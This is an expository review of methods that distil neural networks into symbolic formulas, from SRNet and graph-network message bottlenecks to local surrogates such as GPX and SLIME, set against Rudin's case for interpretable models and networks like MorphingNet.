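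It is unclear how SMPF compares with stronger search engines. The SMPF paper used gplearn to match the earlier work of Alaa and van der Schaar, but gplearn leaves constants to random mutation, so much of its deficit on $e^{-3x_1+x_2}$ may reflect this weakness with constants rather than a limit of symbolic regression. PySR corrects that weakness, and *SymTorch* (2026), a package for replacing parts of networks with formulas, builds on PySR. SRBench 2.0 now provides a harder public test, with a track of twelve mostly real-world data sets that have no known formula. *Improving Neural Symbolic Regression with a Diverse Prior and Post-training Alignment* (2026) uses this track to compare evolutionary, non-evolutionary and neural methods by accuracy, length of expression and running time. There seems to be no published comparison of SMPF with PySR, or any SMPF result on that track. The 2023 figures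 therefore support the claim that tuned building blocks beat untuned ones, but not the claim that SMPF's trees beat ordinary trees with well-tuned constants.

Abroshan and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their method has no theoretical guarantees, so when a run ends with a poor fit, the user can't tell whether the network has no short formula or the search missed it. Gradient descent may also settle on numbers that are only locally the best. The pseudocode lists twelve settings for the user to choose, from the number of trees to the probability of deleting an edge, and the richness of the formulas depends on the function families supplied. They also rule out high-dimensional data such as images, for which the formulas would start out very long. A grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, for example, has 784 features. SMPF connects every feature to at least one middle node at the start, so its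 first formulas would contain at least 784 inner functions, each with two to four constants and each describing the brightness of a single pixel.

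## The case for explaining a network part by part

A formula for a whole network has to cover everything the network does, so it can be very long even when the network does nothing complicated. For example, if 100 particles attract one another, the acceleration of each depends on the positions and masses of all the others, so a formula for it has several hundred variables. But the acceleration is a sum of 99 copies of one short expression, the force between two particles. If one part of a network computes that force and another part adds up the results, a search applied to the first part needs to find only the short expression.

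Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, put numbers on the saving. In their example, a quantity $z$ depends on 100 readings of five numbers each:

$$z = f\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{100} g(x_j)\Big), \qquad g(x) = e^{x_3} + \cos(2x_1), \qquad f(y) = y^2$$

Suppose there are a billion candidate formulas for $f$ and a billion for $g$. If researchers have only the readings and $z$, they can't test a candidate for $g$ without also choosing an $f$, so they have to search $10^{18}$ pairs. But they can first train a network that has one part for $g$ and another for $f$, then record the inputs and outputs of each part. They can then fit a formula to each part separately, which leaves two billion candidates. In general, $N^2$ candidates become $2N$. At a million candidates per second, searching the pairs would take about 32,000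 years, and searching for each formula separately would take about half an hour in total.

Evolutionary search doesn't test every candidate, so these figures aren't actual running times, but the problem is still hard in practice. Cranmer and colleagues used Eureqa, an older evolutionary search program, to find a formula for the acceleration of one of six particles from the raw data for all six. The equation it found fitted badly and made no physical sense.

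The argument assumes that the values passed between the parts are worth fitting, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee. The first part can distort these values in any reversible way without changing the network's output, as long as the second part undoes the distortion. If a network computes a quantity $y$ in its first part and squares it in its second, the first part could instead pass on $y+\sin y$, and the second could recover $y$ before squaring it. No textbook formula recovers $y$ from $y+\sin y$, so the second part would no longer have a short formula, although the whole calculation still would.

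### SRNet: one expression per layer

SRNet, the method of Luo and colleagues, applies the idea to ordinary networks, where nothing rules out such distortions. It approximates the outputs of layer $i$ by

$$\hat h_i = w_i\, f_i(\hat h_{i-1}) + b_i$$

Here $f_i$ is an evolved expression that returns a single number, and $w_i$ and $b_i$ are lists of constants that give each unit in the layer its own scale and shift. The input $\hat h_{i-1}$ is the approximation of the previous layer, so errors carry forward. Luo and colleagues used one expression per layer, rather than one per unit, because they wanted it to describe what the whole layer does.

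SRNet stores the expressions in a form called *Cartesian genetic programming*. Each expression is a 10 by 10 grid of operations instead of a tree, and whole numbers specify which function each operation applies and which earlier results it uses. A mutation changes some of these numbers. A candidate has one grid for each layer, and a population has 200 candidates. In each generation, the program makes mutated copies of a single parent, without crossover.

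Evolution chooses only the form of $f_i$, and a numerical method finds $w_i$ and $b_i$. For a hidden layer this amounts to fitting straight lines. If one plots a unit's recorded outputs against the values of $f_i$, the slope of the best line is the unit's scale and the intercept is its shift. SRNet uses Newton's method, which takes account of the curvature of the error as well as its slope:

$$p \leftarrow p - H^{-1}\nabla \ell$$

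The vector $p$ holds the constants, $\nabla\ell$ is the gradient of the error, and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of the error's second derivatives. Since the squared error is a quadratic function of the scale and shift, a single step reaches the minimum. For layers with many units, SRNet switches to L-BFGS, which estimates the curvature from recent gradients and doesn't store the full Hessian. SRNet is therefore a memetic algorithm, like PySR.

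Selection works layer by layer. The program compares the first-layer expressions of all candidates and keeps the best. It feeds that expression's output to every candidate's second-layer expression, keeps the best of those, and continues to the last layer. The winners, which may come from different candidates, form the next parent. This preserves a good expression even if the rest of its candidate is poor. However, the program scores each expression only on how well it reproduces its own layer, so a first-layer expression can score well by capturing most of the variation in that layer while discarding a small part on which the output depends.

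Luo and colleagues ran SRNet 30 times on each of 17 networks. Twelve of the networks had learned known functions, half of them standard test problems for symbolic regression and half laws of physics. These twelve networks had two or three hidden layers of three to five units. The other five were classifiers with hidden layers of 100 or 200 units.

### Every activation on one line

Using one expression per layer restricts the layer's approximated outputs to a straight line. For example, in a layer of three units with scales $(1, 2, -1)$ and shifts $(0, 0.5, 1)$, the approximated outputs move from $(0, 0.5, 1)$ to $(1, 2.5, 0)$ as $f_i$ rises from 0 to 1. The outputs of a real layer with three units can vary in three independent directions. The restriction also applies to a layer of 100 units, because all 100 approximated outputs depend on the same number.

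Later layers can't recover what the first expression leaves out. The units combined in an expression for the second layer are all scaled and shifted copies of $f_1$, so the surrogate for the whole network is a function of $f_1(x)$ alone. Any two inputs with the same value of $f_1$ therefore get the same output.

This does little harm when the answer depends on one combination of the inputs. Coulomb's law, for example, gives the force between two charges as $q_1q_2/(4\pi\varepsilon r^2)$. For a network trained on this law, SRNet's first expression was $\log\big(q_1q_2/(\varepsilon r^{1.5})\big)$, which groups the variables correctly except that the exponent of $r$ should be 2. The mean squared error at the output was only 0.0015. But the complete formula raises a function of this logarithm to the fourth power and adds a sine, whereas the force is simply proportional to $q_1q_2/(\varepsilon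 r^2)$.

A network trained on $2\sin(x)\cos(y)$ shows what can go wrong. With $x$ and $y$ between −1 and 1, SRNet found

$$1.69\sin(x) - 0.01y + 0.0021$$

The target's cosine is missing from the formula. Over this range $\cos(y)$ averages 0.84, and twice that is 1.68, so the formula is close to the target with $\cos(y)$ replaced by its average. The later expressions only subtract one unit from another, so all the non-linearity in the result comes from the first layer. SRNet's error on that layer, 0.053, was the largest first-layer error among the six networks in the main text, as one would expect if the layer's outputs varied with $x$ and $y$ in different directions. The network may also have learned the cosine poorly, which would have a similar effect.

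Luo and colleagues suggest comparing this network's outputs with the formula to find where the network departs from the real relationship. But at $y=1$ the correct multiple of $\sin(x)$ is 1.08, so the formula is more than 50% too high there, and someone making the comparison could mistake an error in the formula for one in the network. Luo and colleagues notice a related weakness in two other networks, where the error at the output exceeded 1. They explain that a real output layer is a weighted sum of many units, which an equation with one variable can hardly imitate.

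Short expressions for the layers do not always combine into a short formula for the network. For a network trained on the simple function $3+2.13\ln|x|$, the combined formula has several tangents nested inside a sine. Another combined formula was too long to print in the main text.

### SRNet against LIME and MAPLE

Luo and colleagues compared SRNet with LIME and with MAPLE, which also fits local linear models but uses a random forest to decide which examples count as near. SRNet has to cover all inputs with one formula. On the regression networks they judged from plots that, within the training range, SRNet's curves were smoother than LIME's and closer to the network than MAPLE's. For the classifiers they gave the accuracy on test points, apparently measured against the network's own classes:

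| Data set | LIME | MAPLE | SRNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 71.3% | 92.1% | 100% |
| AIDS cases | 90.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Mushrooms | 93.8% | 98.2% | 75.6% |
| Breast cancer | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cars | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The income result looks like a clear win for SRNet, but the formula behind it does almost nothing. It uses three features: codes for relationship status ($x_6$) and race ($x_7$), and capital gain ($x_9$). With $s = x_7 + x_9 - x_6$, the score for earning over $50,000 a year is

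$$-14.16 - \frac{0.42 - 0.00043s}{0.489 + 0.0025s}$$

The codes are small whole numbers and capital gain is never negative, so the fraction stays between about −0.2 and 0.9, and the score stays between about −15 and −14. The score for the other class stays near +15. The formula therefore puts everybody in the lower income class, whatever their relationship status, race or capital gain. If it agreed with the network on every test point, the network must have put them all in that class too. The formula is therefore no evidence that the network uses race to classify people, although Luo and colleagues conclude from it that the network's classifications depend on all three features.

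On the mushroom data, SRNet produced a linear formula in four of the 22 features and did much worse than LIME and MAPLE. Luo and colleagues say this is because the 1,000 sample points were too sparse in 22 dimensions. But the other two methods used the same kind of sample, so the single number per layer is at least as likely a cause.

### Why adding messages helps

The networks that Cranmer and colleagues studied leave less room for hidden distortions. A *graph network* treats a set of objects, such as particles, as nodes joined by links. Its edge function takes the properties of two particles and returns a list of numbers called a *message*. The network adds up the messages that reach each particle, and its node function uses this sum and the particle's own properties to predict the particle's acceleration. Newtonian mechanics has the same structure, with forces in place of messages, but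 the network is trained only to match the accelerations, so nothing in the training requires its messages to equal the forces.

The addition restricts what the messages can be. Leave mass aside and suppose that the network predicts perfectly for any number of particles. Write $f_k$ for the force from neighbour $k$, $e_k$ for the corresponding message and $\phi$ for the node function. With a single neighbour, $\phi(e_k) = f_k$. With several neighbours, the forces add up and so do the messages, which gives $\phi(\sum_k e_k) = \sum_k f_k$. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

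$$\phi\Big(\sum_k e_k\Big) = \sum_k \phi(e_k)$$

A continuous function with this property is linear. If the messages have as many components as the forces, $\phi$ is also invertible, and its inverse is linear too. Each message $e_k = \phi^{-1}(f_k)$ is therefore a linear transformation of the true force.

For instance, in two dimensions each message might contain the sum and the difference of the two force components. The forces $(3,1)$ and $(1,2)$ then become the messages $(4,2)$ and $(3,-1)$, which add up to $(7,1)$. Half the sum and half the difference of 7 and 1 are 4 and 3, the components of the total force. The node function couldn't undo a non-linear distortion after the addition. If the messages contained cubes, forces of 3 and 1 in the same direction would give $27+1=28$, but so would a single force of about 3.04, even though the total force is different.

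The derivation holds only approximately, because no trained network is perfect. The simulations also had four or eight particles, never two. With a fixed number of particles, each message can contain a constant offset that the node function subtracts, and the fitted formulas do contain such constants. The linear transformation may also depend on the receiving particle's properties, including its mass, so the messages could represent accelerations instead of forces.

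The last step of the derivation depends on how many components the messages have. If they have 100 and the force has two, $\phi$ no longer has an inverse, because many different messages lead to the same force. The network can then spread information about the force over the components in any way that the node function can undo.

Cranmer and colleagues tested this by training the same type of network in four ways. The standard version had 100 message components, and the *bottleneck* version had one for each dimension of the space, so two or three. The third version kept 100 components but added an *L1 penalty*, which grows in proportion to the size of the messages and pushes unneeded components towards zero. The fourth, the *KL* version, made the messages random and penalized components that departed from a standard bell curve.

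Linear combinations of the true force components explained at least 94% of the variation in the strongest message components of the bottleneck networks, but at most 4% in the standard networks. The formula search covered eight simulations: charged particles, springs, and attractions proportional to $1/r$ and $1/r^2$, each in two and three dimensions. It recovered the force law from all eight bottleneck networks, six networks with the L1 penalty, four KL networks and none of the standard networks. Yet the standard networks predicted accelerations about as well as the bottleneck networks, with errors of 0.047 and 0.046 respectively on the two-dimensional spring.

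For the $1/r$ force in two dimensions, the search returned

$$e = \frac{4.59\,m_2\Delta y - 15.5\,m_2\Delta x}{r^2}$$

Here $m_2$ is the mass of the sending particle, and $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are the distances between the two particles along each axis. The constants 4.59 and −15.5 come from the linear transformation and show which direction in space this component measures. The power of $r$ is right, because $\Delta x/r$ and $\Delta y/r$ give the direction of the force and the other $1/r$ gives its strength. The formula was also easy to choose from the Pareto front, because its mean absolute error was 0.47, against 2.48 for the next simpler one, and longer formulas only reduced the error to 0.38.

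### The dark-matter formula

Recovering known laws shows that the method works, but Cranmer and colleagues also tried it on a problem with no known answer. A *halo* is a clump of dark matter held together by gravity, and the task was to predict how dense the matter around each halo is compared with the average. The data came from a simulation with 215,854 halos. The network linked halos that were within about 150 million light years of one another. It had 100 message components and an L1 penalty, and after training only one component still varied noticeably. Separate searches on the edge and node functions, joined together, gave

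$$\hat\delta_i = C_1 + \frac{e_i}{C_2 + C_3M_i}, \qquad e_i = \sum_{j \neq i}\frac{C_4 + M_j}{C_5 + (C_6 d_{ij})^{C_7}}$$

where $\hat\delta_i$ is the predicted excess density at halo $i$, $M_i$ and $M_j$ are masses, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between two halos. The mean absolute error was 0.088. A formula that the researchers had designed by hand from existing theory had an error of 0.121, and always predicting the same value gave 0.421.

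Cranmer and colleagues interpret the sum as an influence that declines with distance. The decline is extremely steep because the fitted exponent $C_7$ is 20.3. A neighbour 10% nearer than a certain distance counts at 89% of its full weight, and one 10% further away counts at 13%. The formula therefore comes close to adding up the mass inside a sphere, as the hand-designed formula does with a fixed radius. The main differences are that its radius is fitted to the data and that neighbours have less effect on heavier halos.

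The result is useful to astronomers, but it is weaker evidence that the formula explains the network. After the search, Cranmer and colleagues refitted all the constants to the true densities, to avoid accumulating errors from the two separate fits. In another test they left the densest fifth of the halos out of the training data. The search returned the same form of expression, and they again compared predictions with the true densities:

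| | Error on the training halos | Error on the densest halos |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.081 | 0.089 |

On the halos left out of training, the formula's error was more than a third lower than the network's, so the formula doesn't reproduce the network's behaviour there. None of these errors measures how closely the formula matches the network, because they compare both models with the simulation.

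### SymTorch and five ways of training

The SymTorch software makes this procedure available for any network built in the PyTorch library. The user wraps a component, such as an edge function, and passes data through the network while SymTorch records the component's inputs and outputs. PySR then searches for a separate formula for each output. Once the user has chosen formulas from the Pareto front, SymTorch replaces the component with them. The formulas stay fixed, but gradients can pass through them, so the rest of the network can train further to compensate for their errors. The user can also restore the original component.

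Using a separate formula for each output avoids SRNet's restriction to a line, but a component with 100 outputs then needs 100 searches. Each search also gets harder as the number of inputs grows, so the developers compressed the layers of a small language model before fitting formulas to them.

*SymTorch* also repeats the experiment with particles, using four particles in two dimensions and four forces. It adds a fifth way of training, *pruning*. The network starts with 100 message components, and the software gradually switches off those that vary least until only two remain, about two-thirds of the way through training. PySR then searched for formulas for two message components in each network, which makes eight per training method. The other columns give the mean absolute error of the predicted accelerations:

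| Training | Messages with the right form | Charges | $1/r$ | $1/r^2$ | Spring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4 of 8 | 18.20 | 0.26 | 24.07 | 0.24 |
| Bottleneck | 8 of 8 | 19.12 | 0.25 | 25.25 | 0.16 |
| L1 penalty | 6 of 8 | 18.06 | 0.32 | 21.67 | 0.20 |
| KL penalty | 4 of 8 | 39.80 | 15.40 | 57.80 | 7.29 |
| Pruning | 8 of 8 | 19.40 | 0.28 | 23.77 | 0.23 |

A reader could learn less from the standard networks than even their four successes suggest, because three of the four are partial. Both spring messages contain only $\Delta y$, so the other half of the force must be somewhere among the remaining 98 components. One of the $1/r^2$ messages also covers only one direction.

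You can't tell from a network's accuracy whether its parts are readable. The standard and pruned networks had the same data, began with the same number of message components, and had nearly equal errors, but the force law was fully readable in only one of them. On the spring, the KL networks' error was about 30 times the standard network's, yet both messages had the right form.

The search program was also the same in every case, so the difference came from training. A restriction in a network's design or training that favours one kind of solution is called an *inductive bias*, and *SymTorch* treats a suitable one as a condition for useful distillation. Without it, a network may split one function across several components that make no sense on their own. A failed search can't prove that this has happened. But Cranmer and colleagues also used linear fits, which didn't depend on any formula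 search, and found almost no trace of the forces in the strongest components of the standard networks, so a better search program would not have helped with those components.

The successes therefore depended on what the researchers knew before training. They knew that the forces act between pairs and add up, and for the bottleneck they also knew how many dimensions the forces have. *SymTorch* presents pruning as a way to do without the number of dimensions, but its appendix describes pruning until the messages match the dimension of the system, and it is unclear how the software would choose that number by itself. People who receive a finished network can't add a bottleneck to it. They could train a new network with one, but its formulas would describe the new network rather than the original.

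### Searching for the layout as well

*Graph Symbolic Distillation* (Yao, Reuter and Xu, 2026) studies materials and chemistry problems where researchers don't know which layout is right, so a program searches for it. The program assembles a graph network from a menu of steps, including four ways of combining messages (sum, mean, minimum or maximum). It chooses the steps using *Monte Carlo tree search*. It completes a partial design at random, trains the resulting network, and returns more often to the partial designs that led to low errors. The best design becomes the *teacher*, and a second program fits formulas to the inputs and outputs of the teacher's parts.

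Both searches use SISSO, which builds a long list of candidate terms by applying algebraic operations to the inputs, keeps the terms most closely related to the target, and looks for a weighted sum of a few that fits well. SISSO is not evolutionary, because it has no population, mutation or crossover. The results are therefore evidence about explaining networks in parts, but not about genetic programming.

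Yao and colleagues first replaced the teacher's parts with formulas, in some versions adding linear corrections for what the formulas missed. They then cut the result down to something a person could read. The table gives the typical size of the errors (the root mean squared error) for the versions they chose to shorten:

| Property | Coefficients before shortening | Test error before shortening | Error of the short formula on all data |
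|---|---|---|---|
| Band gap of a solar-cell material | 304 | 0.0049 eV | 0.0163 eV |
| Energy of dissolving a molecule in water | 220 | 1.16 kcal/mol | 1.81 kcal/mol |
| Energy of binding a molecule to a metal surface | 801 | 0.27 eV | 0.66 eV |

These errors measure accuracy, though Yao and colleagues call it fidelity, because they are differences from the true property and not from the teacher's predictions. A formula with hundreds of coefficients is barely readable, and shortening it made it much less accurate. On the binding data, a model with 1,912 coefficients had a test error of 0.23 eV, not far below that of the model with 801. Over all the data, reducing the smaller model to two main terms raised the error from 0.21 to 0.66 eV. SISSO applied directly to averaged features, without any network, reached 0.69 eV with four terms, so the network added little accuracy for formulas this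 short.

Results for longer formulas give some support to the argument that fitting parts saves work. Distilling a 30-term formula from the network took about 3.6 hours on one consumer graphics card, and the formula had an error of about 0.47 eV. Direct SISSO took about 12 hours on 128 processor cores to find a seven-term formula with an error of about 0.57 eV. The comparison is rough because the hardware and inputs differed. A 30-term formula is also hard to read, even if each term is simple.

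## The case for local formulas, or for models built as formulas

A complicated network may have no short formula, either as a whole or for its parts. Some researchers therefore fit a formula to the network's behavior near one input at a time. Others prefer to train a model that people can read from the start, rather than explain a complicated one.

### GPX

LIME is already local, but it can only fit straight lines. According to *Sparse and Faithful Local Explanations with Piecewise Linear Surrogates*, a 2026 ICML paper, this often makes LIME's explanations unfaithful and unstable, because a feature's effect can change even within a small neighbourhood. The paper's proposed remedy is to join several straight pieces. The Genetic Programming Explainer (GPX), which Ferreira, Guimarães and Silva published in 2020, instead uses evolutionary search to find the shape of the formula.

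GPX samples points around the chosen input from a normal distribution, whose width it takes from the training data. It records the model's output at each point and runs gplearn with a population of 100 expressions, scoring each by its error on those points. The resulting formula can leave out some features, so the ones it includes show which features matter near the input. Its derivatives show how much each one matters.

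Ferreira and colleagues trained a random forest, a neural network and a support vector machine on each of 20 public data sets, then explained 100 predictions from each model. On the classification data, GPX's formulas gave the same class as the model at 89.9% of the random points, compared with 85.2% for small decision trees and 65.8% for LIME. On the regression data, GPX and the decision trees had similar errors (0.065 and 0.083), while LIME's averaged 7.577. But they scored each method on the same 1,000 points it was fitted to. The test therefore shows that evolved formulas can match a model closely on those points, but not how well they match it at other points nearby.

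The published examples also call for caution. For two places in the Boston housing data, GPX imitated a random forest's price predictions with

$$\frac{p^2 n}{28.39} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{i}{l} + p$$

Here $p$ is the number of pupils per teacher, $n$ the concentration of nitric oxides, $i$ the share of land in non-retail business use, and $l$ a measure of poverty. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that $p$ matters near both places. However, in both formulas the price rises with $p$, whereas in the data set it tends to fall. The pupil-teacher ratio averages about 18 and the price, in thousands of dollars, about 22, so $p$ may appear in the second formula mainly because it is roughly the right size.

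### SLIME

Random points around an input can describe cases that never occur, such as a house with more bedrooms than rooms. In 2025 Fong and Motani proposed SLIME (Supralocal Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations), which also fits a local formula but adds real cases to the synthetic ones. In the version built into *SymTorch*, the program finds the $J$ data points nearest to the chosen input $x^*$. It then draws synthetic points from a bell curve around $x^*$, with half the variance of those neighbours. The network $f$ supplies the output for all of them, and PySR looks for the formula $s$ that minimises

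$$\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{synthetic}} \pi(z)\,\big[f(z)-s(z)\big]^2 \;+\; M\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{neighbours}} \big[f(z)-s(z)\big]^2, \qquad \pi(z)=e^{-\lVert x^*-z\rVert^2/\sigma^2}$$

The weight $\pi(z)$ makes synthetic points count less the further they are from $x^*$. It is 0.37 for a point at distance $\sigma$, but only 0.0003 for a point that is $\sigma$ away in each of eight features. A real neighbour has the weight $M$ at any distance, so $M$ largely determines whether the formula follows the network on real cases or close to $x^*$.

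SymTorch's *SupraLocal Interpretable Model Agnostic Explanations (SLIME)* demonstrates the method on two spirals of points that wind around each other, one for each class. A network classified 99.75% of the points correctly. Near the point (8.2, 3.4), PySR used 50 neighbours and 10,000 synthetic points and found a rule with no measurable error. With $u$ for the horizontal position and $v$ for the vertical one, the rule assigns class 1 if

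$$u\,(0.54 + 0.049\cos v) > 2.91$$

and class 0 otherwise. A simpler rule on the Pareto front, $u > 5.84$, was almost as good. Both rules fail further out. They put everything to the right of the boundary in class 1, but the outer arm of the class 0 spiral passes through that area, near (15, −3).

*SymTorch* also compares SLIME with LIME on eight tabular data sets, six for classification and two for regression. The developers trained a network on each set, picked five inputs from it at random, and scored both methods on 500 new points from the neighbourhood of each input, which makes this a fairer test than the one for GPX. On the classification data, LIME predicted the same class as the network on less than half of the neighbourhood (weighted by closeness) for 11 of the 30 inputs. SLIME did so for two. SLIME wasn't always better, since at one input in the Adult income data, LIME matched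 the network's probabilities almost exactly and SLIME didn't.

The regression results were even more one-sided, with SLIME scoring a higher $R^2$ than LIME at all ten inputs. SLIME's median was still only about 0.2, and at four inputs it did worse than a constant equal to the neighbourhood's average. LIME's scores went as low as −74, which is too low for curvature to be the only cause. A straight line can always be flat, so a least-squares line fitted to the same neighbourhood should score close to zero at worst. LIME ran with its library's default settings and probably fitted its lines to a wider region than the one used for scoring. The comparison therefore mixes the benefits of curved formulas and a well-matched neighbourhood.

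Some of SLIME's formulas seem harder to interpret than LIME's lines, although according to the documentation they are no harder. One formula for the income data divides 1 by a nested expression in nine of the 108 features. A line with nine features would have nine slopes, which a reader could look at separately.

### What local formulas leave out

A local formula can answer a question about one case, such as which changes would have raised this applicant's score. *SymTorch* recommends local formulas for components whose overall behaviour is too complex to compress into one expression. Abroshan and colleagues object that such explanations give little understanding of the model's global behaviour, and collecting many of them doesn't solve this problem. Dividing each of eight features into five ranges gives 390,625 regions. Each explanation needs its own search, and the formulas don't show where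 they stop applying. Unusual behaviour can also go unnoticed in regions that nobody asks about.

Local formulas are also hard to compare with one another. Three of SLIME's five formulas for the California housing data contain median income divided by average household size. The other two use both features but never divide one by the other. The network may treat those districts differently, or PySR may have found another approximation that happened to fit. Repeating the search with different random seeds would help distinguish these two possibilities.

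Sometimes the differences between local formulas are informative. *SymTorch* cites a study by Vafa and colleagues (2025), who trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict planetary motion. The predictions were accurate, but symbolic regression found different force laws for different samples, which suggests that the networks had not learned Newton's single law.

### Rudin's dilemma

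Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, opposes explaining black boxes when the stakes are high. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that an explanation that matched the model everywhere would equal the model, so nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model only 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and users can't trust it if they can't tell when it is wrong.

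She adds that a surrogate can closely match a model's predictions and still misdescribe how the model works. Most programs that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. Both are correlated with race in the data, so a surrogate could reproduce the predictions well by using race, even though the program does not.

Training a network can be useful even when a formula can replace it. *SymTorch* includes a network trained on ten measurements of temperature along a rod, together with the general form of the heat equation. The developers sampled 5,000 points from the network, and PySR returned $\sin(3.144x)\,e^{-1.981t}$. The true solution is $\sin(\pi x)\,e^{-1.974t}$. The network is no longer needed once this formula is found, but its 5,000 points made the search easier.

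Whether an error in an explanation matters depends on the question. Suppose a bank's network approves a loan when its score exceeds 0.5, and a formula is never more than 0.05 away from that score. If the formula gives an applicant 0.6, the network's score is at least 0.55, so the network approves the loan. This conclusion holds even if the formula is slightly wrong for every applicant. If the formula gives 0.52, the network's score could be on either side of 0.5, so the formula can't show whether the loan is approved. This reasoning requires a limit on the error that holds everywhere, but fitted formulas usually come with only an average error on a sample.

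The 90% example also assumes users can't tell when the explanation is wrong. For a single case, they can run both the network and the formula, and discard the formula if the outputs differ. But the two may agree for different reasons, so the share of correct explanations could be well below 90%. This check detects the errors in Rudin's dilemma but not the ones in her example about race.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) replies to Rudin by comparing explanations with scientific models, which also leave things out. It argues that a simplified explanation can still provide understanding if its users know where it is inaccurate. This condition is demanding because users of a surrogate formula rarely know where it fails, whereas an engineer who ignores air resistance knows that the result will be poor for a feather. The paper also points out that interpretable models are simplifications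 too. They simplify the world, however, and their formulas describe exactly what the models compute, so Rudin's complaint about fidelity doesn't apply to them.

Scientists can use an approximate explanation as a source of hypotheses. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) accepts this use if other evidence supports the hypothesis. Even a faithful explanation of an accurate model doesn't show that nature produces the outcome in the same way. Rudin suggests calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. A summary can be useful without being complete, so her dilemma applies most strongly to people who offer the formula as the reason for a particular decision.

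### Does a readable model cost accuracy?

Rudin would replace the black box with a readable model, which is only attractive if that model predicts well. She calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for tables of data with meaningful features. In her work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Her team found errors in the data partly because they could read the models, and correcting these errors improved the predictions much more.

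*Interpretable machine learning for genomics* takes the opposite view, that readable models cannot handle many interesting real-world problems. Which view is right probably depends on the problem. On the breast cancer data that Alaa and van der Schaar used, XGBoost ranked patients better than the PREDICT equation, but PREDICT is only one equation, and a search on the same data might find a better one.

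Genetic programming can run that search by fitting formulas to the true labels instead of a network's outputs. *Interpretable Non-linear Survival Analysis* (2025) does this for survival data, partly because explanation methods can contradict one another. A readable model may still need analysis after training. *No silver bullet* argues that people who inspect even a simple model by hand tend to give reasons with unnecessary conditions, and that a program should compute the shortest sufficient reasons instead.

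### Networks that are formulas

Gradient descent can also produce a readable model if the network is built from suitable operations. In an *equation-learner network*, each unit applies a fixed operation, such as a sine or a multiplication, to weighted sums of its inputs. To represent $y = 2x_2\sin(x_1) + 1$, one unit takes the sine of $x_1$, another multiplies the result by $x_2$, and the output layer doubles the product and adds 1. Training includes a penalty that pushes unnecessary weights towards zero. After the user deletes these small weights, the remaining network is the formula. As in ordinary symbolic regression, the user must choose the operations in advance.

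A *Kolmogorov–Arnold network* learns the shapes of its functions. Like the trees in SMPF, it has a one-variable function on every edge and adds the results at the nodes, but its functions are *splines*, curves made of short polynomial pieces. Splines can follow almost any smooth shape, but each piece adds constants. To get a readable formula, the user replaces every spline with a familiar function of similar shape, which introduces new errors.

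Gao, Yi and Sun (2026), in *MorphingNet*, try to avoid both problems with units that can change from one familiar function into another during training. In its simplest form, one type of unit computes

$$J(z) = \frac{e^{qz}-1}{q}, \qquad q = \alpha + i\omega$$

where $z$ is a weighted sum of the inputs. If $\omega$ is 0, the unit is an exponential curve. If $\alpha$ is 0, its real part is $\sin(\omega z)/\omega$. Values in between give oscillations that grow or fade, and a third parameter adds power laws and logarithms. Meijer G-functions offer a similar range, but most of their settings have no familiar form, whereas every setting of this unit does. Other units multiply two sums together.

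The program starts with more units than it needs, removes those that contribute little, and refits the rest. The result is accurate but long. A further step tries to replace parts of it with functions from a library, and keeps a replacement only if the error stays close to the original. On one artificial data set with 50 inputs and a million rows, this step reduced a formula with 519 constants to the following one, shown here with rounded constants:

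$$y = 0.80\,e^{b}\sin a$$

$$a = 1.72x_4 - 0.23x_2 - 0.17x_3 + 0.62, \qquad b = 0.06x_1 + 0.04x_3 - 0.12x_2$$

Only four of the 50 inputs remain, and a reader can work out what they do. With the others at zero, raising $x_4$ from 0 to 0.55 increases $y$ from 0.46 to 0.80, and raising it further to 1 lowers $y$ to 0.57.

Gao and colleagues compared these networks with evolutionary programs on eight types of problem with known formulas. The table gives the median normalised error on test data, and the size of the formulas from noise-free data before any shortening by the library step:

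| Method | Error without noise | Error with noise | Operations / constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| MorphingNet (rational units) | 0.000008 | 0.0040 | 30 / 130 |
| Operon (evolutionary) | 0.000097 | 0.0055 | 13 / 16 |
| PySR (evolutionary) | 0.0024 | 0.0091 | 20 / 13 |
| Equation learner | 0.0095 | 0.024 | 31 / 46 |
| Kolmogorov–Arnold, splines | 0.0049 | 0.0082 | not given |
| Kolmogorov–Arnold, formula | 0.015 | 0.017 | 33 / 34 |

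The equation learner and the exported Kolmogorov–Arnold formulas were less accurate than both evolutionary programs. MorphingNet was the most accurate, but its lead over Operon was small on noisy data, and a formula with 130 constants is hardly readable. In a separate test, the library step recovered the exact generating formula in 96 of the 104 cases where the library contained the necessary functions, and in none of the 34 where it didn't. Several of the generating formulas closely resembled the network's building blocks, which made the test easier.

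At the three lower noise levels, MorphingNet reached an $R^2$ above 0.999 on 96–97% of the 130 problems with known formulas in the original SRBench. The best published method did so on 88%. These results come from a preprint by MorphingNet's developers. They are good evidence that a network can be readable and accurate when a short formula exists, but they don't test Rudin's claim about medical or criminal records, where there may be no such formula.

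### Why people still explain existing networks

Replacing a model with a readable one doesn't explain the decisions the original model has already influenced. US courts use COMPAS, a commercial program, to predict whether people will be arrested again. Rudin reports that three simple rules based on age and past crimes are as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. Courts could switch to the rules, but a defendant whom COMPAS has already scored still needs to know how COMPAS works.

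The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS and concluded that the program depended on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems to be non-linear and may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. She is criticising the method, and whether COMPAS depends on race is still a reasonable question. The company keeps the program secret and profits from it, so she sees no way around the secrecy except policy.

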